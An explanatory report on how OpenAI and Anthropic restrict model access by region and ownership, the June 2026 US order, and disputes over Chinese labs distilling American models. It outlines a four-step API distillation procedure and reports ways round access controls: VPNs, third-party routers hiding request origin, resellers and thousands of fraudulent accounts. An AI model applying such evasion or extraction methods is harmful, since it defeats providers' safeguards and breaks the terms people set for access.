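# How OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models by region and by ownership

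## What exactly did OpenAI and Anthropic restrict?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large language models, the systems behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Each publishes a list of the countries and territories where people may use its services, and China is on neither list. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking software traffic from places not on its list. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported places, even when those companies operate where Anthropic offers its services. Both measures are the companies' own rules, separate from a US government order of June 2026 that worked differently.

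Many of the restrictions concern the application programming interface (API), which developers' software uses to send requests to a model and receive its answers. A firm that builds a translation app on Claude, for instance, does not have a copy of the model. Its app sends each customer's text over the internet with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the firm's account, and receives the translation back. Every request passes through machines run by the AI company or a cloud provider, so the company can refuse requests, which it could not do if anyone could download the model and run it themselves.

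A list of supported regions is a simple rule for deciding which requests to refuse. Any country missing from the list is an unsupported region, and the provider need not name it or give a reason for excluding it. Under a regional restriction, the provider refuses service based on where the user or the traffic is located, whereas under an ownership restriction it refuses service to a company because of who owns or controls that company, wherever it operates.

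API access also lets developers copy a model's abilities through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of prompts, stores the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model gains part of the first one's skill with a fraction of the original effort. Developers routinely do this legitimately, often with their own models. It is unauthorized when it breaks the terms of the company whose model supplied the answers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, forbid customers from using the service to train competing models, or reselling it, without Anthropic's approval.

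### OpenAI's notice of June 2024

OpenAI notified developers in China by email, and screenshots of the messages circulated on social media in June 2024. On 25 June, a spokeswoman confirmed that the company was "taking additional steps to block API traffic" from regions where it does not support access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). The start date was 9 July. The warning did not name the countries, but Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that China, North Korea, Iran and Russia were among those not on OpenAI's list of supported countries.

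The July 2024 change affected how OpenAI enforced its restrictions, but not who was allowed to use its models. ChatGPT had been unavailable in China since its launch in November 2022, and some Chinese users were already reporting account bans in April 2023, according to a Caixin Global timeline. OpenAI's guidelines already warned that people who used its products from an unsupported country might lose their accounts. Bloomberg noted that many developers in China still reached the tools through virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from, and by other means. OpenAI then set a date from which it would act against the traffic itself, under a rule that had stood for well over a year.

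The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received the warning and tried to comply by blocking traffic from the unsupported regions. The developer ran several projects, each with its own API key, but could not tell which key was producing that traffic, and OpenAI did not appear to supply that information. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI's support staff said the access came from China or Hong Kong. The source appeared to be an app on Cloudflare Workers that made up about 5 percent of the traffic.

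Cloudflare Workers runs a developer's code in data centres around the world, usually near the person using the app. A request to OpenAI can therefore leave from Hong Kong even if the developer has never been there, which is probably what happened here. The developer was trying to obey the rule but received a warning because a small share of the traffic came from an unsupported region. A Chinese-owned company sending all its requests from an office in Singapore would not have received this warning.

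### Anthropic's rule of September 2025

Anthropic set out to block that second case. Terms that Anthropic (2024) issued for customers on Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI models, already limited use to the countries and regions it supported. But companies from restricted regions kept getting access, partly through subsidiaries they had incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The post is dated 4 September, while most coverage is dated the 5th, partly because of time zones. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) appeared at 5:06 a.m. UTC on the 5th, when it was still the 4th in San Francisco.

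Anthropic's post uses control as its general test. It prohibits use by companies and organizations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not permit its products, regardless of where they operate. This "includes" entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

The word "includes" means that majority ownership is only one way to fall under Anthropic's rule. A company with a smaller Chinese stake can also fall under it if the stake brings control. Bloomberg described the scope more narrowly, as any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China. The rule also covers other countries, though China is the only one the post names. The Decoder listed Russia, Iran and North Korea as well, and cited a *Financial Times* report that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent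 and Alibaba, three of China's largest technology companies.

Anthropic's commercial terms bind business customers to its Supported Regions Policy and apply the policy to their users too, so a German firm with a Claude-based app may not serve people in Shanghai. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that someone has broken the policy, without having to prove it. A separate clause covers US export controls and sanctions.

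### Which companies does the wording cover?

Some invented companies make the reach of the 2025 wording easier to see. Suppose that Yunmo, a software group with its headquarters in Shanghai, has three investments abroad:

- It owns all of Merrow, a subsidiary in Singapore.
- It owns exactly half of Tallis, a joint venture in Germany. A German manufacturer owns the other half.
- It owns 60% of Corran, a holding company in Singapore, and Corran owns 60% of Ostrel, a software firm in Canada.

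Anthropic bars Merrow because a company headquartered in an unsupported region owns 100% of it. It also bars Corran under the same rule, because such a company owns 60% of it.

The sentence about majority ownership does not cover Tallis, because Yunmo's stake is exactly 50% and the sentence applies only above 50%. Whether the general test covers Tallis depends on more than the size of the stake. If Yunmo appoints the chief executive or holds a casting vote, most people would call that control. If every decision needs both partners, Yunmo can block decisions but cannot force them through, and the post does not define control in a way that settles whether a veto is enough.

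Ostrel is the awkward one. Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36,

so Yunmo's economic share of Ostrel is 36%, well short of a majority. Counting link by link gives the opposite answer. Yunmo has a majority in Corran and so can normally decide how Corran votes. Corran has a majority in Ostrel and so can normally decide who runs it. Anthropic's word "indirectly" makes clear that chains count, but the post gives no method for counting them. The general test points towards exclusion, because control passes down a chain of majorities undiminished while a claim on profits shrinks at each step. Ostrel is probably barred, then, though because of who can give it orders and not because of the arithmetic.

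| Invented company | Yunmo's stake | More than 50% owned? | Under control from an unsupported region? | Result under the 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrow | 100%, direct | Yes | Yes | Barred |
| Corran | 60%, direct | Yes | Yes | Barred |
| Tallis | 50%, direct | No | Depends on voting and appointment rights | Open |
| Ostrel | 60% of 60% | No if stakes multiply (36%); yes if each link counts | Probably | Probably barred |

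If three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a business in Canada, they hold 60% between them. The plural "companies" in the majority sentence fits adding the stakes together, but the post contains no instruction to do so, and three owners with no agreement among themselves may not control the business. The majority sentence counts only stakes held by companies, so it does not apply if the owner is a person living in Shanghai. Even if that person held 80%, the business would fall under the rule only through the general test.

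### The policy in force since November 2026

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced changes to its policies, including the Supported Regions Policy, that took effect on 12 November. Most were meant to clarify existing rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the policy covers any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organizations there. Individual shareholders are therefore now treated the same way as companies. A joint venture with exactly 50% ownership from an unsupported region still falls outside the majority clause, so whether its ownership brings it under the policy depends on what "control" means.

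Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) sorts those whom Anthropic excludes into three groups:

- people physically located in an unsupported region;
- companies registered in an unsupported region, together with their employees, even those working in a supported one;
- companies in which people or organizations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.

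An engineer who works for a Moscow bank from Paris belongs to the middle group. It is less clear whether the exclusion also applies to the engineer's private account. The affected products include the Claude chatbot, the programming tool Claude Code, the API, and Claude models available through cloud platforms and resellers, according to *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), a report on the tightening by the Russian business daily Kommersant.

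Reports differ on whether the policy applies to owners who are in unsupported regions or to owners who are citizens of unsupported states. EconoTimes describes the first, while *Anthropic закрыла доступ к Claude для бизнеса, связанного с Россией* (Telyashev, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Vesti, describes the second. A Russian citizen who lives in Berlin and has founded a company there could use Claude under the first description but not under the second. Meduza's phrase, people "from" unsupported regions, could mean either.

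Russian media reported the restrictions as new. Telyashev reported that Anthropic had introduced a total ban on companies from Russia, China and several other countries. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state agency, attributed the restrictions to a new version of the company's terms. Both listed Russia, China, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen as unsupported. Kommersant identified the clause on corporate control as the key change, but noted that Anthropic called the update a clarification.

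Meduza, an independent Russian outlet, compared the November version of the Supported Regions page with an archived copy from 12 May 2026 and found them identical. That comparison shows only that the rule existed by May. The ownership part was already in Anthropic's September 2025 post, eight months earlier, so Kommersant's "key change" was more than a year old. The clause on employees abroad is not in that post, but it was added by May 2026 at the latest. Anthropic spoke of clarifying the page, whereas Meduza found no difference, but by either account no new ban began on 12 November.

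### Do other companies have an ownership restriction?

When Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called it the first formal and public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. There is little evidence about whether OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. EconoTimes compared the two companies in November 2026 and reported an ownership clause for Anthropic but none for OpenAI. It reported that OpenAI's new measure would, from 20 November, require model gateways (services that pass customers' requests straight to its models) to obtain approval. The article is short and may have left out an OpenAI ownership clause, though that would be an odd omission in a comparison of the two companies' rules. The safest reading is that OpenAI's known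 restrictions concern places and channels, while Anthropic's also concern owners.

### The US government order of June 2026

A US government order restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality for a little under three weeks in mid-2026. On Friday 12 June, the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released that Tuesday (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Fable 5 was open to the public with added safeguards, while Mythos 5 was open only to trusted partners. Chow describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

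The order restricted access by nationality, which is not a criterion in Anthropic's own rules. It applied to a Canadian in Toronto, whom the Supported Regions Policy does not restrict. CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. An American working for a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore was not covered by the order but was subject to Anthropic's ownership restriction.

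Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, including Americans, and left its other models running. It later announced that Fable 5 would return globally on 1 July, but gave no date for Mythos 5. "Globally" presumably meant the places on Anthropic's own list, which was the same in November as in May.

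## Why did the companies restrict access, and do the rules address distillation?

OpenAI gave almost no explanation for the block it announced in June 2024. Commentators guessed that the reason was US policy towards China, security, distillation, or legal risk.

The dates only modestly support the distillation theory. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that academics and open-model builders were already worried in 2022 and 2023 about terms that forbade training competitors on API outputs. OpenAI therefore had a reason to care before July 2024, but it began raising the problem privately only after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The legal theory is also incomplete, because in June 2026 Congress had still not passed a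 bill to extend export controls to technology that foreign customers reach through the cloud (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI restricted access from China for legal reasons, it was probably anticipating a duty that did not yet exist.

### Anthropic's stated reasons

Anthropic gave a longer explanation in its September 2025 post. It argued that the laws of authoritarian states can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies find it hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. This argument supports restricting access by ownership as well as location, because a subsidiary in Singapore still answers to a parent company that the Chinese government can give orders to.

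Anthropic's next concern was that these companies could use Claude to build applications that end up serving hostile militaries and intelligence services. It then raised distillation more tentatively, saying the companies "could also potentially" use the models to advance their own AI and compete with firms from the United States and allied countries. Anthropic therefore named competition as a reason, but not as the leading one.

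An unnamed Anthropic executive put the military and intelligence motive first when speaking to the *Financial Times*, and gave the company's own estimate of the cost to revenue, in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Hughes (2025) noted in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* that Anthropic also expected to lose some business to rivals. The company could afford the loss, having raised $13 billion that same week, according to RTÉ.

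In the post, Anthropic also backed strong export controls on chips, which it considers more important than the access rules. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China's Communist Party close the gap in AI. By July 2026 Anthropic was urging tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were catching up fast through unauthorized distillation, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

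### How distillation through an API works

Suppose a lab wants its own model (the student) to get better at fixing software bugs, and it can use a stronger model (the teacher) through an API. The lab would go through four steps.

1. It chooses the prompts, here a large collection of broken programs with instructions to fix them.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores what comes back. That can be the repaired program, the reasoning that led to it, or a grade for an attempt by the student.
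3. It filters the results. With software this is fairly easy, because the lab can run each repaired program and discard the ones that still fail.
4. It trains the student to predict the stored text piece by piece, adjusting the student's parameters so that the teacher's wording becomes more probable.

Google researchers introduced a stricter form of the technique in 2015, in which the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its choices. If the teacher gives one next word a 70% chance and another 20%, the student is trained to reproduce both numbers. An API customer normally sees only the word the teacher picked, which is why Lambert describes today's practice as making synthetic training data.

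The first step takes a lot of work. Such datasets have held on the order of a million prompts, and finding good prompts is often the hardest part, according to Lambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Lambert also thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. A student model trained only on final answers has little to imitate on a hard problem.

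The student model is still unfinished after the fourth step. Labs now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. The teacher model can write the tasks or grade the attempts, but the student has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power.

### What an access rule can change

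An access rule affects the second step. If it works, the lab cannot send its prompts to that teacher or use it as a grader. The rule does not affect answers the lab has already stored, or the filtering and training, which run on the lab's own machines.

The lab can also switch to a different teacher model. Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model rather than the most advanced one, and a lab can download many capable models and run them without anyone's permission. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. The lists of supported regions for Claude and ChatGPT do not affect those sales.

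An access rule makes it simpler to decide which requests to refuse, because distillation is hard to recognize from a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If Anthropic knows that a customer belongs to a Chinese AI lab, it can refuse the first request without waiting for a pattern to emerge.

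The access rule also affects what counts as adversarial distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defines the term partly by unauthorized access, which includes getting around a provider's geographic or identity controls. Under Anthropic's rule, a Chinese lab violates the terms as soon as it buys access to Claude, even if it does so openly, whereas without the rule it would violate them only when it trained a competing model.

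But the rule is poorly targeted at distillation. It would shut out a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Singapore that will never train a model, but not a Canadian start-up that copies Claude, which only the ban on training competitors covers. Other defences address the conduct directly, wherever the customer is based. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called stopping distillation ultimately "a technical question". Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines machine learning with human review to spot customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate synthetic data in bulk. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, it tightened how the API handles that reasoning in 2026, beginning with new accounts, where it saw the most distillation-related abuse.

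### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs. OpenAI said it had observed users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways round its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation.

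Anthropic followed on 23 February, accusing three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board, described this as the most detailed of the American companies' reports.

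| Lab | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Approximate share | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three and accounts for less than one exchange in a hundred, while MiniMax accounts for nearly four in five. Spread over all the accounts, the total comes to

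16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

A busy programmer could produce that many in ordinary use, so volume alone would not expose a typical account. But few accounts may have been close to the average. Anthropic did not publish how much accounts varied, and it said that some of the traffic went through resellers who mixed it with requests from unrelated customers.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how useful the data was. An exchange can be one line or a long program, and a single software task may take dozens of exchanges, so 13 million of them could yield far fewer training examples. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 held 20 billion. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 4 billion.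 Lambert judged that the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect.

Even a large collection of outputs may not improve a student model, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make the student worse. But Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that the lab valued the outputs it was getting.

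Anthropic said it had identified the labs "with high confidence" from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

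In a letter dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic told Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, about a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. A Reuters report carried by Euronext put the campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Lawfare gives the same number of exchanges but "more than" 25,000 accounts. Either way, the average is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or some 26 a day over the 45 days. The total is about 1.7 times that of the three February campaigns combined.

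According to Lawfare, the letter warned that such campaigns would help Chinese companies more quickly reach the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview, an advanced Anthropic model. It also warned they would help China's army and turn American research spending into a subsidy for competitors. These are predictions, and the counts of exchanges cannot confirm them.

### How the accused firms and Chinese officials replied

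The companies accused of distillation have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately respond about Anthropic's letter. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. None of the six replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

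In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and US officials threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations of distillation lacked evidence and legal backing and amounted to a double standard. It added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary, notes that the ministry denied the charge while arguing that the practice was common in both countries. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

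The US agencies also called distillation legitimate and objected only to the fraudulent accounts and disguised traffic. This weakens the charge of a double standard, because anyone can download many Chinese models and learn from them without a false account. The ministry's legal objection is stronger. Toner describes the breach as a contractual violation, which is much less serious than the "theft" described in much American commentary. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the theft language lays the groundwork for sanctions and for export controls on models and algorithms.

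The ministry's one technical argument was that Chinese models appear too soon after the leading American ones for copying to explain them. Lambert's account partly supports this. He thinks Claude Fable 5, released in June, came too late for distillation from it to have affected Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July. The timing does not rule out distillation from earlier versions of Claude.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

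American officials make the largest claims. The September advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models, and says the well-known figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's training cost leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The House report finds that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, while Anthropic says the progress depends on them "in significant part".

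Toner accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation, but she told senators that public information does not show how much it contributes to Chinese developers' progress, and that it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She considers several other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese scientists. Chan, testifying to the House committee on China in April 2026, described distillation as one of several ways Chinese labs cope with scarce computing power, along with trying to build more efficient models.

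Much of the disagreement is about how much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own practice, rather than from imitating stored answers. A good enough collection of answers gives a lab most of what it needs if models learn mainly by imitation, but if they learn mainly by practice, the lab still needs chips, engineers and months of work. Lambert argues that the balance has shifted towards practice and that distillation therefore matters less than it once did. He still expects distillation to help when a model enters a field where American labs are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

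A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the extracted data and compare the results. Only the accused labs could do this with their own models. Without such a test, the public evidence is too weak to support the advisory's word "core". Distillation probably does meaningfully improve some labs' models at particular skills, especially agentic coding. The newsletter Interconnected argues that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent labs than for big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

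Scarce chips also make the API more attractive. Lambert describes distillation as a way for a lab to rent computing power it cannot buy, since the American company's machines produce the data. Anthropic argues that export controls limit distillation too, because doing it at large scale requires advanced chips. Both can be right, since a lab needs few chips to collect the answers but many to train on them. Lambert does not support Anthropic's campaign, but also thinks that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation.

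### Is the security rationale a commercial one?

Anthropic's critics can point out that a rule against Chinese-controlled companies also hampers Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic has both security and commercial reasons to refuse a customer like MiniMax, so such cases can't show which motive came first. Better evidence is how it treats customers it has a security reason to refuse but a commercial reason to accept, or the reverse.

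Anthropic's ownership restriction excludes a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Singapore, so Anthropic gives up that revenue. A company that cared only about competition would happily sell to the chain, whereas one worried about compelled data-sharing might not. The restriction doesn't exclude a French competitor, even though it is a commercial threat. Since the rule depends on the reach of foreign governments rather than on who competes with Anthropic, it fits the security rationale better.

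The rule still has some commercial value. Chhabra cited it to the Senate right after saying that AI companies should put national security first, and a reputation for doing so is useful to a company seeking tighter controls on its rivals' chips. A broad rule is also easier to run than one that has to distinguish hotel chains from AI labs.

Independent evidence supports the military concern. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents. An earlier Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline and using material from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found that researchers linked to China's army widely use distillation to build small, specialized models that can run locally. Those findings support Anthropic's fear about where Claude's abilities might end up, but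 they offer less support for the ownership restriction, because a military institute inside China was already in an unsupported region before September 2025.

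## What happened to Chinese developers, and how did Chinese-language media report it?

OpenAI's block, which began in July 2024, mainly affected two groups of developers in China. According to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, some had built "wrappers" around ChatGPT, while others were building Chinese language models and training them on OpenAI's outputs. A wrapper is an app with its own design and customers that passes each request to someone else's model. It stops working when it loses access to that model, whereas a developer building its own model loses only a source of training data.

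Neither group had ever had dependable service. Developers told Lu that requests sent directly from Chinese addresses had only sometimes gone through, and many already used a virtual private network (VPN) or a third-party router. Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* gave another reason to expect limited harm. AI websites in China must register with regulators and get their approval, so many Chinese companies that relied on GPT ran it on websites abroad. Caixin Global, Caixin's English edition, also noted that Chinese developers with overseas servers had reported no immediate impact.

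On 10 July, the first full day of the block, seven developers in cities from Guangzhou to Dalian said they were still using GPT through VPNs and third-party services, Jiang reports in *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs*. They were also planning to use domestic models. The sample is small and the developers are anonymous, but their accounts suggest that the block at first inconvenienced developers more than it cut them off.

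### What did Chinese vendors offer OpenAI's users?

Chinese AI companies began advertising replacements on 25 June 2024, the day news of OpenAI's emails spread. Alibaba made an offer, and nearly ten other developers followed, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. The terms below come from Pandaily; Dong's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024); Computerworld's *OpenAI models still available in China via Azure cloud despite company ban* (2024); and, for Tencent, the Chinese-language Global Times article by 赵 (Zhao, 2024), *断供加快自研!OpenAI限制中国用户访问,中国AI接受真正考验*.

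| Vendor | Free allowance | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (now Z.AI) | 150 million tokens | For heavy users, free tokens to match their OpenAI usage |
| Tencent | 100 million tokens | For companies that moved by 31 July; free migration tool |
| Baidu | 50 million tokens | For new business customers until 25 July; extra tokens to match OpenAI usage |
| SenseTime | 50 million tokens | Staff to help with the move |
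| Alibaba | 22 million tokens | Advertised as the most cost-effective option |
| 01.AI | 100 yuan of credit | 50% bonus on any further payment |
| MiniMax | Free monthly use of one model | Technical support during the move |

The fixed allowances were worth less than they sound. SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts other developers' models, was charging 4.13 yuan per million tokens for Qwen2-72B, one of Alibaba's larger models. At that price, the Alibaba and Zhipu allowances come to

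22 × 4.13 ≈ 91 yuan and 150 × 4.13 ≈ 620 yuan,

or roughly $12 and $85. Prices varied between models, so this gives only a sense of scale. An app with many customers could use up either allowance quickly, and its owner would have gained more from Zhipu's or Baidu's promise to match its OpenAI usage.

Some vendors also made switching technically easy. Moonshot and MiniMax had built their APIs to accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer needed to change little more than the web address, the key and the model's name. Moonshot said this could take five minutes. Prompts were a bigger problem, because a prompt refined for months on GPT may work badly on another model. 01.AI therefore offered to help developers adapt theirs.

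It is harder to tell how many developers accepted these offers. A senior executive at iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, told investors that its API traffic surged after the block, according to Liu in *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. The executive had an interest in saying so, and the reported claim included no figure. Lu found that developers on social media were unconvinced that Chinese models could replace OpenAI's right away. They had been paying for routers and putting up with unstable connections to reach GPT, which suggests that they saw a gap in quality.

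### Did Microsoft's Azure stay open to customers in China?

Companies in China could still get OpenAI's models from Microsoft, which had the right to sell them through its cloud platform, Azure, and did not copy OpenAI's block. On 25 June 2024, Microsoft published a guide on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, that showed OpenAI's users how to move to Azure. In July, it told Computerworld that "there has been no change" and that eligible customers in China could use models hosted outside the country. It gave the same answer for Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*.

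Liu and Osawa reported in *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China* that three Azure customers in China confirmed they still had access. According to Computerworld, two of them said they had used OpenAI's API to train models that they sold to Chinese customers. Lu reported that Microsoft said such training broke its terms. If the two customers described their work accurately, the block did not stop people in China from using OpenAI's models to train others, the use that would later worry OpenAI most. OpenAI also still earned money from China, because its agreement with Microsoft entitled it to 20% of Microsoft's income from selling GPT services.

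Microsoft told individual developers in mainland China that they would lose access to Azure OpenAI from 21 October that year, while companies could keep it. Microsoft cited "local regulatory requirements" in its notice, according to MLex (2024). The word "local" suggests that the cause was Chinese regulation rather than OpenAI's policy or American law.

Sales to companies then grew into a large business. ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026), and the models it used were largely OpenAI's. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also customers. 字母榜's business commentary *字节留住微软中国* (2026) ("ByteDance keeps Microsoft in China") reported that a Microsoft executive told staff in July 2025 that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China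 than in any other sales region. AI revenue there had grown 400% in 2024, though from a low base. 字母榜 attributed the demand to the overseas operations of ByteDance and similar companies.

In November 2026, ByteDance was in advanced talks with Microsoft to spend about $500 million more, mainly on OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) says that OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in the preceding months that Chinese firms were distilling its models, though the report did not accuse ByteDance of this. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, opposed the sale in a committee press release, *Moolenaar* (2026).

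### Who lost Claude after September 2025?

The clearest case is Trae, a programming tool that ByteDance runs from Singapore and the kind of product Anthropic's ownership rule was meant to cover. Trae removed Claude in November 2025, about two months after Anthropic announced the rule, according to Chang and Hsiao in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*. It is unclear which models its users switched to. Trae also offered other models, so losing Claude was less serious for it than losing GPT was for an app built on GPT alone.

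Other companies kept access to Claude for much longer. Claude had "quietly flourished in China" because businesses got round the rules, according to Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. A co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code only in 2026, in the week after Anthropic announced identity checks, and did not know whether the checks were the reason. Anthropic's measures therefore took effect company by company, so their impact is harder to measure than that of a block with a single start date.

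Some customers that lost access to Claude were not Chinese-owned. Goldman Sachs withdrew Anthropic's models from its Hong Kong bankers in April 2026, and JPMorgan Chase did the same in June. Both acted on a strict reading of Anthropic's terms, according to *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026), a column mostly about the separate US government order of that June. Both banks are American, so the relevant rule is Anthropic's regional restriction.

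Nicholas Cook, the lawyer who called the ownership rule the first of its kind, expected its immediate commercial effect to be modest because Chinese groups had already been choosing their own technology. *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, from CGTN, the English edition of China's state broadcaster, carried his remarks to the news agency AFP. Anthropic's estimate of its lost revenue was not trivial, but ByteDance alone later spent several times that amount with Microsoft, some of it on ordinary cloud services.

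Offers to Claude's users are less well documented than the offers made in 2024. *Claude Completely Banned for Chinese Companies*, a post by the Chinese technology account Data STUDIO, urged companies to adopt domestic alternatives, but it is not evidence that they did.

### Did the restrictions help Chinese AI?

Many Chinese commentators argued that the restrictions would help Chinese AI vendors. They said customers who lost access to American models would buy Chinese ones, and the vendors would use the extra money and experience to improve their products.

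The offers of 2024 show that vendors saw an opening, and investors agreed. uSMART's *AI概念股捲土重來!OpenAI斷供,國產“平替”們集體開卷* reports that on 26 June 2024, shares in several Chinese AI companies rose by the maximum the exchange allows in a day. The sector had fallen by nearly 14% since late March, so part of the jump may have been a rebound. The rise in share prices shows only what investors expected to happen.

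Lu pointed to Google's withdrawal from China in 2010 as a precedent. Baidu's share of the search market rose from under 60% in early 2009 to over 70% in mid-2010, but the first figure dates from about a year before Google left, so some of the growth may have come earlier. Any simple before-and-after comparison for 2024 has the same problem, because several other things were changing at once.

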